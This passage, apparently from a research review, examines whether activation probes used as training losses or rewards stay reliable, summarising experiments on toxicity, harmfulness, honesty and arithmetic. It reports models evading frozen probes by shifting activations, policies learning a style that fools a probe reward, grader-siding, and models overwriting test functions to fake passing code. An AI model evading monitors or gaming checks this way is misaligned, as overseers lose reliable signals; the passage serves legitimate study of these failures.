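Reinforcement learning runs vary widely in length. The Indic model from the first section was trained for 40 steps, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero for over 8,000. The table compares R1-Zero with some published experiments.

| Run | Steps | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Soubki and colleagues, maths problems | 20 | 15 internal features |
| Soubki and colleagues, arithmetic with hints | 100 | Behaviour |
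| Zhong, self-rated answers | 600 | Behaviour |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Over 8,000 | Weights |

The amount of training in a step varies between experiments. Each step used 128 answers in the arithmetic experiment and 64 in Zhong's. R1-Zero's run also had many steps, but it was small compared with its pretraining, as discussed in the first section.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that 86% of R1-Zero's weights were effectively unchanged. That is encouraging, but the paper compared weights and did not test any features or probes. The remaining 14% is a very large number of weights in a model of that size. In four smaller models, the changes were spread across almost every direction available to the weight matrices, so they could in principle have moved any readout. *The Path Not Taken*, which also provides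 evidence about weights, reports that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards barely rotates the main directions of the weight matrices at any point in training.

The direct evidence on features comes from much shorter runs. In the 20-step experiment, the layers that produced the features were frozen, so no feature could have changed direction. The features soon levelled off, but this is weak evidence that longer runs would add little.

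A long run may also be a weaker test of stability than its length suggests. Cai and colleagues found, across eight models and seven training algorithms, that the direction responsible for nearly all of the reasoning gains grows almost linearly during training. If so, the 8,000th step mostly continues the same change as the first few hundred. A readout that this direction doesn't affect will look stable however long the run lasts, but a different reward could still move it quickly.

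*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) suggests how far a fairly short run can change a model when the reward is easy to exploit. Zhong trained a small Qwen model for 600 steps, using the model's own rating of each answer, from 0 to 9, as the reward. The 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but all ended up somewhat different. Some models wrote that they had human feelings, some wrote hyphenated word salad, and one wrote that its answer deserved "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this a toy project, and its reward was a self-rating rather than a concept readout, though both are judgements that come from inside the model.

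### Why a long run on another reward proves little

The Price equation from earlier makes the difference between the two kinds of run precise. Suppose the readout reads a fixed model, and each training step multiplies the odds of an output with reward r by exp(0.01r). For a small step, the average error then changes by about 0.01 × Cov(r, error).

If the reward is for correct maths answers and is unrelated to the readout's errors, the covariance between the two is zero. The average error is therefore the same after 8,000 steps, or 8 million, as it was at the start. This stability doesn't show how large the errors are or how easily training could find them.

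If the score itself is the reward and the errors are normal, as in the best-of-16 example, each step raises the concept by 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the error by 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. After 160 steps the gains are 1.6 and 0.4, about the same as for the best of 16 samples.

With the rare large errors, each step multiplies the odds of an output that the readout overrates by 5 by an extra factor of exp(0.05). These outputs start at 0.5% of the total and rise to 6% after 50 steps, 43% after 100 and 90% after 150. A developer who stopped at 50 steps would see little wrong, and having seen the readout stay accurate through 8,000 steps of maths training would not have warned them.

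Real training also depends on sampling luck and on how updates to one answer affect others, so the step counts are only illustrative. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that a policy can move a long way in directions that affect neither the score nor the true reward, while an "extremely small but well targeted" change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. Wahi concludes that you can't judge which optimisation method is most vulnerable by how far the model has moved from its starting point, because a serious error may lie close to that point.

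### Which habits spread

Ordinary rewards aren't always independent of a readout's errors. If confident answers are more often correct, rewarding correct answers will make a confident tone more common, along with any mistakes the readout makes about it.

Soubki and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on an answer's hidden quality, and some answers also had a trait that the reward ignored. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread if it was more common among good answers and declined if it was more common among bad ones. It couldn't spread if no answer had it to begin with. Their equation attributes a past change to its causes but doesn't forecast the rest of a run.

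Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Knowing which pressures spread misaligned traits would help developers address the cause.

Variety in the training tasks could be one such pressure. Suppose a habit starts in 0.1% of outputs, and each step on a task where it raises the score multiplies its odds by exp(0.01). After 1,000 steps on one such task, the habit appears in 96% of outputs. If the developer divides the 1,000 steps equally among ten tasks, a habit that raises the score on all of them still reaches 96%, but one that raises it on only one task is reinforced for only 100 steps and reaches 0.3%.

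When a truthfulness readout is rewarded, varied prompts should therefore limit the effect of errors specific to one subject. They would do much less about an error that raises the score on every subject, such as scoring confident sentences too highly. Some honest habits, such as leaving out doubtful claims, also raise the score on every subject, and variety alone doesn't favour them over dishonest ones.

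The most general strategy might be to work out what the grader will reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward, from reward hacking, in which it earns reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. Either can happen without the other, so a policy can learn to exploit a readout without representing that the readout exists.

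It is unclear how often reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run sided with their grader more than earlier versions did. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

For an unwanted trait that does spread, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of its score from the reward. This is an ordinary penalty if the developer measures the trait by its effect on the model's text. But if the score comes from a readout of the model's activations, the penalty applies targeted pressure to correct a side effect of indirect pressure, and the readout's errors then matter in the way described above.

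## Experiments that send gradients through the readout

Two studies trained language models with a readout's score in the loss and then checked how well old and new probes worked. With frozen probes, the models' behaviour changed much less than the developer wanted. In the second study, refitting the probe during training changed the behaviour far more.

### A toxicity penalty

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz prompted Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to respond to toxic online comments. They labelled 500 of its responses with a RoBERTa-based text classifier, then fitted a linear probe to predict these labels from each response's average activation at one layer.

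In the supervised arm, the model learned to imitate 10,000 toxic comments, as it might if a developer trained it on unfiltered social media. The loss was

L + λp,

where L is the usual next-token loss, p is the frozen probe's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic, and λ is the strength of the penalty, set to 1 in the main runs. The probe reads the average activation over the N tokens in a batch, so the gradient of the penalty with respect to any one token's activation is

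λp(1 − p)w/N.

The penalty therefore applies the same gradient to an insult as to a comma. The gradient also weakens as the penalty lowers p, and at p = 0.01 it is 4% as strong as at p = 0.5.

In the DPO arm, the probe only labelled data, so no gradient passed through it. The original model wrote five responses to each prompt. The response with the lowest probe score became the preferred response, and the one with the highest became the rejected response. A comparison run chose the pairs using the text classifier's scores instead.

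Both arms also had a version with ten probes, each fitted to a different sample of responses. After training, Wehner and Fritz measured the AUROC of the probes used in training, two held-out probes fitted beforehand, and two probes refitted to the new model.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
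| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic responses 22% or 23% of the time. Supervised training raised this to 38%, and the penalty lowered it by only three responses in 100, which could easily be chance. In a separate test with ten probes, strengthening the penalty by raising λ from 1 to 1,000 lowered the rate only from 37% to 34%.

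This is unsurprising given the choice of data. L rewards the model for predicting toxic words, so the easiest way to satisfy both parts of the loss is to keep predicting those words from activations that look less toxic. The model learned the toxic comments about as well with the penalty as without it. Its perplexity on them (lower is better) was 33.4 with one probe and 33.3 with none.

Wehner and Fritz believe that the penalty lowered the scores of toxic and non-toxic text together, so a new threshold would restore most of the probe's accuracy. This is plausible, since the penalty applies the same push to every token, but AUROC can't confirm it. A uniform shift would have left AUROC unchanged, so the fall from 0.974 to 0.942 must have another cause, such as a small change in the feature's direction or noise.

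### Why DPO with a text classifier looked worse

The DPO rows are surprising because toxicity was harder to decode after training that never used a probe (0.770) than after training on a probe's labels (0.926 and 0.992).

Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO trains a model to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. This training favors keeping the feature that a probe reads if that probe chose the pairs, but not if a separate classifier chose them.

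But the model receives only text in both cases, and the probe was fitted to the classifier's labels. Neither set of pairs rewards the model for removing the feature. The suggestion also implies that the probes used to choose the pairs should hold up best, which was true with one probe (0.977 against 0.938 for the held-out probes) but not with ten (0.987 against 0.994).

Alternatively, the refitted probes may have scored 0.770 after classifier-based DPO because the model produced few toxic responses to train them on. If Wehner and Fritz again used 500 responses to refit each probe, about 55 would have been toxic after classifier-based DPO, compared with 70 or 75 after probe-based DPO. That difference is too small to explain much by itself. However, something did go wrong with the refitting, because the held-out probes scored 0.866 on the same model. The refitted probes missed a better direction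 that was available, so 0.770 understates how much information about toxicity was left.

Chance may also have played a large part. The toxicity rates come from 100 test prompts. If the AUROC figures do too, the classifier run had only 11 toxic responses to rank against 89 others. Its AUROC of 0.770 would then have a standard error of roughly 0.09, and would differ from the single-probe run's by about 1.6 standard errors and from the ten-probe run's by about 2.5. Each figure also comes from a single training run, so the real uncertainty is larger. Wehner and Fritz warn that relying on single runs makes their results noisy.

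Labelling errors could explain the pattern in the table. The same RoBERTa classifier selected the training pairs and later labelled the test responses for toxicity. Training against it would remove responses it scores as clearly toxic and favour toxic ones it misses. A probe that correctly identified a missed response as toxic would then be marked wrong. This would lower the scores of both held-out and refitted probes, but only in the classifier run, as the table shows.

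Some of the drop may still be real. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam et al., 2026), which studied more than 20 language models with a different toxicity scorer, reports that ordinary DPO "significantly pruned" the models' internal representations of toxicity.

Ordinary DPO can move a toxicity readout even though its objective contains no probe. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO made GPT-2 less toxic while barely changing its weights, including those that promote toxic words. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) traced the effect in four models to small changes spread over all the neurons in their feed-forward layers. After DPO, just over half of the neurons contributed less to a toxicity probe's score and the rest contributed more, and the score fell overall. This explains why the score falls, but a lower score doesn't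 by itself make toxic and non-toxic responses harder to tell apart.

Because of the small samples and the shared classifier, the surprising result is weak evidence that training on a probe's labels protects the probe. Repeating the runs with several seeds and a second toxicity judge would take little compute for a model this small. Wehner and Fritz also leave open whether probe-based DPO removed the model's toxic reasoning or just stopped it from reaching the output.

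### A frozen harmfulness probe

Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen ran a cleaner comparison in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026). They started from Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour, both of which comply with harmful requests. Their probes gave positive scores to harmful text, and the probe loss was the only part of the objective that trained the models to be safer.

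1. Give the current model eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and let it write an answer to each.
2. Compute the probe's score z for every token in the answers, from the model's activations at layer 19.
3. Update the model with LoRA to lower the loss.
4. Keep the probe as it is (frozen), train it further on labelled examples run through the new model (continuously updated), or fit a new one from scratch on those examples (retrained).
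5. Repeat for up to 50 steps.

For a single probe, the loss was

average of max(0, 1 + z) + β KL(π₀‖π).

The first term is a *hinge loss*, which is zero for any token that scores −1 or lower and rises linearly above that. The KL term compares the model with its original version only on answers to harmless requests, and β is 4 for Llama and 16 for Mistral.

Suppose two harmful tokens score 3 and 1, and two harmless ones score −1 and −3. Their hinge losses are 4, 2, 0 and 0, an average of 1.5. If training shifts all four activations so that every score drops by 4, the scores become −1, −3, −5 and −7 and the average loss falls to zero, even if the model writes the same text as before.

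Both models evaded the frozen probe in much the way the first section described. The probe loss went to zero, while their scores on StrongREJECT, which rates how usefully a response fulfils a harmful request from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. Plots of Llama's activations over the first five steps show harmful and harmless completions moving together along −w until the harmful ones crossed the probe's fixed boundary. The KL term didn't prevent this because it restricts the model's outputs, not its activations.

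The team also tried a more complicated probe. It had 16 boundaries, computed from non-linear features of the activations, and flagged a token if any one of them did. When this probe was frozen, it was no harder to evade than the simpler one and failed in the same way.

The toxicity and harmfulness results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different measures. Wehner and Fritz found that frozen probes still ranked examples fairly well, and ranking doesn't change when all the scores shift together. The harmfulness experiment used a fixed threshold, which stops working after such a shift.

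### Probes that follow the model

The models complied far less when the probes were retrained or continuously updated. The table gives the results for a single linear probe. Compliance is the StrongREJECT score on 40 harmful prompts that the team didn't use for training or for choosing which checkpoint to test.

| Probe during training | Mistral: compliance | Mistral: AUROC of a new probe | Llama: compliance | Llama: AUROC of a new probe |
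|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Retrained | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Training with the frozen probe led the models to evade it, but it also changed their behaviour a little, especially for Llama. DPO on 750 pairs, a roughly similar amount of data, reduced compliance to 0.15 for Mistral and 0.52 for Llama.

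In the example with four tokens, refitting the probe after the shift would add 4 to its constant b, returning the scores to 3, 1, −1 and −3 and the loss to 1.5. Because the shift doesn't lower the loss for long, training updates the model again, and enough updates may eventually change what the model writes.

If that is why updating worked, the frozen and updated runs differ in two ways. The updated probe is more accurate, and it still provides a gradient after a frozen probe's hinge loss would have reached zero. Training against a frozen probe with a loss that never reaches zero would help separate the two effects. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen team tried such a loss, cross-entropy, only with updated probes, and got results similar to those with the hinge loss.

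#### How far the probes turned

The updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90 degrees, compared with the 17 to 35 degrees that Tsatsos measured under ordinary post-training. This difference doesn't by itself establish that targeted pressure rotated the feature three times as far.

The angle between two probes can be large even if the model hasn't changed. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to different samples from one unchanged model, and the average cosine similarity between them was 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. If two activations always have equal values, the probes (2, 0) and (0, 2) give every text the same score even though they are at right angles.

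Every refit of the harmfulness probes used the same labelled completions, so differences between samples can't explain the probes' rotation. But many directions can separate those completions about equally well, and further fitting can move a probe from one to another. The frozen probe's falling scores are better evidence than the rotation that the activations moved.

#### Broken and evasive answers

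The probe loss penalizes activations that look harmful but doesn't specify what a good answer is. At the checkpoints the team selected from the continuously updated runs, at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. More often, the models steered towards a harmless topic, or appeared to comply but gave nothing usable. Many responses, particularly from Mistral, were broken, with endless repetition or almost no text.

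Broken text counts as safe on StrongREJECT, so part of Mistral's fall to 0.06 reflects damage to the model's answers. The selected checkpoints kept at least 95% of the original models' average score on three tests of general ability, but the damage appeared on harmful prompts, which those tests don't include.

The team also fine-tuned four of the safer Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, and all four lost their safety. One model's StrongREJECT score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its usual refusal training, stayed at about 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The team suggests that further training may override the small LoRA update that had made the models safer, but they didn't test this.

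#### Honesty

In an honesty experiment, the same team trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against deception probes at 16 layers. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The original model avoided contradicting its beliefs 47% of the time. This rose to 63% after training against linear probes, 70% with the non-linear detector described above, and 75% with a linear version of that detector.

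The model's answers stayed coherent after training. When asked for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented both whistleblowers and suppressed records, while the trained model disputed the premise.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the team chose the honesty checkpoint with the best MASK score and then reported that same score. For harmfulness, they chose checkpoints on one set of prompts and reported compliance on another. With 100 prompts, each percentage also has a standard error of four or five points. The team reports honesty results only for continuously updated probes, so we don't know whether frozen ones would have failed here too.

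### Which kinds of stability survived

None of these experiments tested an old feature dictionary (meaning 1) or directly tested the feature's causal role (meaning 6). The table covers the other four meanings.

| Meaning | Toxicity penalty, frozen probe | DPO on a probe's labels | Harmfulness loss, frozen probe | Harmfulness loss, updated probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. A refitted probe finds the concept | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
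| 3. The original probe still ranks examples | Mostly | Yes | Apparently | Not reported |
| 4. Its threshold still works | Probably not | Not reported | No | Not reported |
| 5. It is right about the policy's own outputs | Mostly, for ranking | Yes, for ranking | No, at the old threshold | Not reported |

*held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a 2026 post from Aether Research, names two of these failures. A monitor is *evaded* if its old threshold no longer flags bad outputs, and *degraded* if its scores no longer separate good outputs from bad ones. The frozen harmfulness probe was evaded but apparently not degraded, so a new threshold might have made it usable as a monitor again.

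The last cell in the table matters most for a developer who plans to rely on a refitted probe. The AUROC figures of 0.87 to 0.90 come from labelled completions in a public dataset. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen team also tested new probes on other data, including answers that the original model had written to the fine-tuning prompts. Good results on such text show that the trained model still recognises harm in what others write, but a probe could still miss harmful text of a kind that only the trained model produces.

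### What refitting requires

Refitting a probe during training is an old idea, but the probe's score during training can mislead. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to classify tweets while hiding the author's race, gender or age from a second classifier, which kept learning alongside it. The second classifier's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, but a fresh classifier of the same design, trained afterwards, reached 56% to 63%. They concluded that developers can't trust the score of a classifier used in training and need a separate check.

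Elazar and Goldberg's training did remove some of the information, since fresh classifiers had reached 59% to 72% without it. The harmfulness training removed almost none, possibly because a language model can change the probe's output by writing something else, unless it is also rewarded for harmful answers. Elazar and Goldberg's network had to process the same tweets throughout, so it could only make the classifier fail by hiding the information. In the retrained runs, harmfulness became harder to decode at some later layers, which is a slight sign of the hiding that Nanda worries about.

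Refitting a probe doesn't always restore its performance, even when training doesn't target the probe. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on a coding reward lowered a frozen probe's performance from 0.864 to 0.714. Probes refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the drop.

A developer who refits a probe also needs correct labels and examples that resemble what the policy now writes. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen team refitted their harmfulness probes on the same 1,500 labelled completions at every step. The labels stayed accurate because the text never changed, but the policy's writing did change, and the labelled set would not necessarily include its new kinds of evasive or broken answers. Refitting on old text corrects for shifts in the activations, but not for new kinds of harmful text that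 the probe misjudges.

The obvious remedy is to label fresh outputs from the policy during training. For toxicity or harmfulness, a person or a separate judge model can do this by reading the text, although the toxicity study shows the risk of using the same judge for both training and testing.

Honesty is harder, because a probe can score perfectly on the labelled examples for the wrong reason. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) fitted truth probes to trials in which the model complied, and tested them on trials with a rival, which gave the model an occasion to deceive. If a model always gives the true answer when it complies, a probe can learn to read the answer the model is about to give instead of the truth. In the most extreme case, a frozen probe and a refitted one both scored 1.000 on the compliant trials, but on the rival trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080.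 Refitting helped in another case, where a frozen probe fell to 0.282 and refitted probes reached 1.000, so neither freezing nor refitting is always safer.

Labels also limited the honesty training. The labelled lies came from prompts that instructed a model to deceive. New probes fitted to those examples had an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 on more examples of the same kind. On MASK, where models lie under pressure, their AUROC was 0.73 for the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training. A better probe would need labelled examples of lies told under pressure, with new ones added as the policy's lies changed. Such labels are hard to get, which is a large part of why developers want to use a probe for honesty.

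## Experiments that use the readout as a reward score

When a probe's score is the reward, no gradient passes through the probe, so the policy learns mainly by writing text that scores well. Two experiments of this kind had opposite results. Goodfire rewarded a 12-billion-parameter model for correcting its own false claims, and the model then made fewer of them. Two Stanford students rewarded a much smaller model using a probe that recognised correct arithmetic almost perfectly, and the model's arithmetic got worse.

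### Rewarding corrections of false claims

Prasad and colleagues trained Google's chat model Gemma-3-12B-IT on about 20,000 questions that call for long answers full of facts. To get labels, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract about 5 million claims from the original model's answers and check them by web search. Gemini marked 23% of the claims as unsupported. Prasad and colleagues then fitted four probes to the original model's activations. These probes are more complex than a linear probe because they also learn which tokens to weigh most heavily.

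1. The policy answers a question. One probe marks out each factual claim, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is false.
2. If that probability is at least 0.7, the policy sees the claim again in a separate prompt and writes 32 replies. Each reply keeps the claim, corrects it or withdraws it.
3. The original model acts as a judge. It checks that each reply is legible, reads as part of the answer, and identifies the error specifically.
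4. A third probe scores the corrections and a fourth scores the withdrawals. Both read the activations of a fixed copy of the original model.
5. Training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward is therefore given for the replies, and the policy receives no direct reward for getting a claim right the first time. An illegible reply scores −0.2 and a vague one scores 0. A good correction scores the probe's estimate of its success, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Withdrawals score less because they are easier.

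Prasad and colleagues also lowered the reward for withdrawals whenever these made up more than 40% of replies. This probably mattered a good deal, because the probes alone might have produced a policy that withdrew everything and fixed very little. After 60 steps, the policy properly withdrew about 50% of the false claims that the probes caught and fixed fewer than 3%. By step 360, it withdrew 36% and fixed 17%.

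The run lasted 360 steps of 32,768 replies each, about 12 million in total. It used a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.02, and Prasad and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current policy every 192 steps. The probe's highest and lowest possible rewards for a correction differ by 0.85, so under the formula for the optimal policy, the odds between two such replies could change by a factor of e^42.5. If the penalty helped, it did so by slowing the policy's change.

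### Where the 58% comes from

Goodfire's headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of that reduction depends on running the probes alongside the model after training. The averages below come from the three sets of runs in the paper's appendix.

| Stage | False claims left per answer | Reduction so far |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, without help | 15.8 | 10% |
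| Replies inserted into the answer as the policy writes it | 9.6 | 45% |
| After subtracting the claims that the replies fix or withdraw | 7.4 | 58% |

Only the 10% shows up in the model's unaided answers. The 35 points in the next row arise because a model that has just corrected itself makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. Much of this benefit does not require training. The original model made about a quarter fewer false claims when given the same detection probes and inserted replies.

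Still, the 10% change is real. The policy's answers contained almost as many claims as before (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6), so it didn't get there by saying less. Prasad and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the replies they had collected for the probes. That model reached a 39% reduction with the full set of probes and inserted replies, but without them its answers were no more accurate than the original model's.

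The same Gemini model labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so any mistake the probes learned from its labels would count as a success in the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues spot-checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

Their results contain one clear case of a bad habit spreading. The detection probes sometimes flag true claims. The original model kept such claims 37% of the time, but the trained policy almost always corrected or withdrew them. Per answer, it changed or withdrew about one true claim and fixed or withdrew three false ones. It did this because keeping a claim earned no reward, while any legible and specific correction earned at least 0.1. Prasad and colleagues had also fitted the reward probes only to replies about false claims, so the probes had no examples of a true claim being "corrected".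 In the terms of the first section, meaning 5 failed for a kind of reply that was missing from the probes' training data.

### Why the probes still worked afterwards

Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on the trained policy's activations, and Goodfire found the results encouraging. The policy wrote 32 replies to each flagged claim. The test identified the most common action among them, usually a correction or a withdrawal, and then chose the reply with the highest probe score. The chosen replies properly fixed or withdrew 55.5% of the false claims when the probes ran on the original model's activations and 55.3% when they ran on the policy's.

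This test would miss a moderate decline in the probes. A single reply succeeded 52% of the time without selection, and choosing among 32 replies raised the total by only about three points. Selection raised the share of claims that the policy fixed outright from 17% to 23%, but some of that increase may come from taking the most common action.

The detection probe gives better evidence. At the threshold of 0.7, it caught 62% of the original model's false claims and raised 1.2 false alarms per answer. On the trained policy's answers and activations, it caught 61% and raised 1.3 false alarms per answer. Its threshold still worked (meaning 4), and it was still about as accurate on what the policy wrote (meaning 5). But its score was used to choose which claims to train on and was never part of the reward.

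Prasad and colleagues' experiment can't support their claim, in Goodfire's announcement, that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations." The reward came from a fixed copy of the model, so changing the policy's own activations could not by itself raise the reward. The announcement gives this as the reason for using a fixed copy. Training therefore put only indirect pressure on those activations, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, and the finding that the probes still worked after training is further evidence about ordinary post-training.

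The experiment did test whether the policy would learn to write replies that fool a fixed reader. It mostly didn't, apart from the habit of "correcting" true claims. The paper warns, "It is plausible that with further optimization this changes". The share of claims that the policy fixed was still rising when the run ended at step 360, so we can't tell where the improvement ends or whether a decline follows, as it does in Gao and colleagues' curves.

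The trained policy also stayed close to the original by one measure, differing by 0.013 to 0.019 nats per token on long answers, and by slightly more on false claims than on true ones. But an earlier section showed that 0.013 nats per token can be enough for misjudged outputs to take over. These figures also cover the policy's answers, whereas the reward applied to its replies.

### A nearly perfect probe for arithmetic

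A Stanford course project from June 2026 is the closest paired test of the argument that this kind of training is safe. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) first measured a probe under ordinary reinforcement learning and then used the probe as the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 62 from 97, 11 and 46 by writing 97 − 46 + 11. A short program checks the answer, so the experimenters always know whether the probe is right.

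Yeung and Ramaswamy began with 100 steps of training on the program's verdicts, which raised accuracy from 29% to 55%. They fitted linear probes to predict, from the activations at the end of the model's reasoning, whether an answer would be correct. A probe fitted before this training had an AUROC of 0.904, and one fitted afterwards reached 0.980. The earlier probe had an AUROC of 0.953 when applied to the trained model without refitting. Using the new probe to pick the best of 16 finished answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

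Ordinary training had made the concept easier to decode (meaning 2) and left the old readout working (meaning 3), which is strong evidence of stability.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then replaced the program's verdict with the probe's estimated probability that the answer was correct. Run A started from the model the probe was fitted to, and Run B from the earlier model, before any reinforcement learning.

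| Step | Run A: probe score | Run A: accuracy | Run B: probe score | Run B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Run B went wrong almost immediately, whereas in run A the score and the accuracy stayed close together until about step 30, when the score kept climbing and the accuracy fell. A developer who stopped run A at step 20 would have seen a higher score, slightly better accuracy and no sign of a problem. When Yeung and Ramaswamy later tested the final models on new puzzles and counted only the first answer in each response, accuracy was 24% for run A and 7% for run B.

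### What the policy learned to write

In the responses used to fit the probe, correct answers tended to come with a tidy style of reasoning. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven signs of this style, such as numbered steps, "therefore" and claims to have verified the result. In the model trained on the program's verdicts, 15% of responses had at least three signs, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32.

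After run B, every response had at least three, including the wrong ones, and the correlation had dropped to 0.03. The model had learned to present its work like a model that solves the puzzles, even when its answer was wrong. For example, when asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

This closely resembles the confident tone in the earlier example. A fixed test set wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the probe's near-perfect AUROC was measured on responses in which style and correctness went together.

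Style may not be the whole explanation. The counts of these signs come from run B, which learned to commit to one answer early. Run A reached the same score by writing many answers in a single response. Yeung and Ramaswamy didn't add the tidy phrases to wrong answers and rescore them, which would have shown directly how much the phrases affected the score. They suggest fitting a probe to solutions rewritten in neutral prose but haven't tried it.

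### A reading model that kept changing

The probe's weights stayed fixed in both runs, but Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded its reading model from the latest checkpoint at the start of each round of training. Within a round, the policy could raise its reward only by writing different text. Between rounds, though, the same text could start to produce different activations and a different score.

The rise to 0.99 may therefore come from both misjudged outputs and shifted activations. The new writing style shows that misjudged outputs contributed. Rescoring a saved set of early responses with each later reading model would measure any shift, which is the transmission term in the Price equation, but Yeung and Ramaswamy don't report this.

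They did test whether the direction's causal role had changed (meaning 6). They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the reasoning, let the model continue, and compared the effect on its accuracy with the effect of adding an equally large vector in a random direction.

| Strength of the push | Probe direction, before run A | Probe direction, after run A | Control direction, after run A |
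|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7 points | +4 points | −2 points |
| 1 | +2 points | +8 points | −2 points |
| 2 | −3 points | −5 points | 0 points |

The control direction came from another probe that also predicted correctness but wasn't part of the reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that rewarding the probe turned a direction the model hadn't used into one that partly controls its accuracy.

The data are too limited to support that conclusion. Each test used about 100 puzzles, so a difference of 8 points has a standard error of roughly 6 points. Most of the difference also came from the random direction, which lowered the share of puzzles solved from 23.7% without any push to 17.0%. The probe direction raised it only to 25.3%. The idea deserves a larger test, but the effect on the direction's causal role is unknown for now.

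### Multiplying the probe by the checker

In a further run, Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the program's verdict, which is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a readable wrong one and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1, however high the probe's score. The collapse did not recur. After 100 steps, the model got 61.1% of its first answers right, compared with 58.3% for training on the verdict alone, but that difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18 when each puzzle counts once).

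This protects the model because the program has the right answer to check against. A developer who wants to reward truthfulness usually has no such program, and wouldn't need the probe if they did. Multiplication also still gives some advantage to correct answers in the style the probe favours, since a correct answer that the probe scores at 0.5 gets about half the reward of one it scores at 0.99.

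The coursework project's probe-reward experiments cover only one small model and one task, with a single run from each starting point. Yeung and Ramaswamy reproduced the good result under ordinary training in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with an AUROC of 0.974, but they didn't have the compute to reward the probe at that size.

### Penalising shortcuts

A readout can also correct a reward from another source. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems with a loophole that let them overwrite the function that tested their code. Both models learned to replace the tests with a line that prints a success message. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini cheated in 99.9% of its responses and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%.

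To discourage this, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming. In one pair, a worker either closes support tickets without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of sentence gave them a "shortcut" direction. They scored every response along it and converted the score into z, the number of standard deviations above the average for responses to the same problem. If z was positive, they multiplied the reward by

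1 − ασ(z),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1, and α sets the strength.

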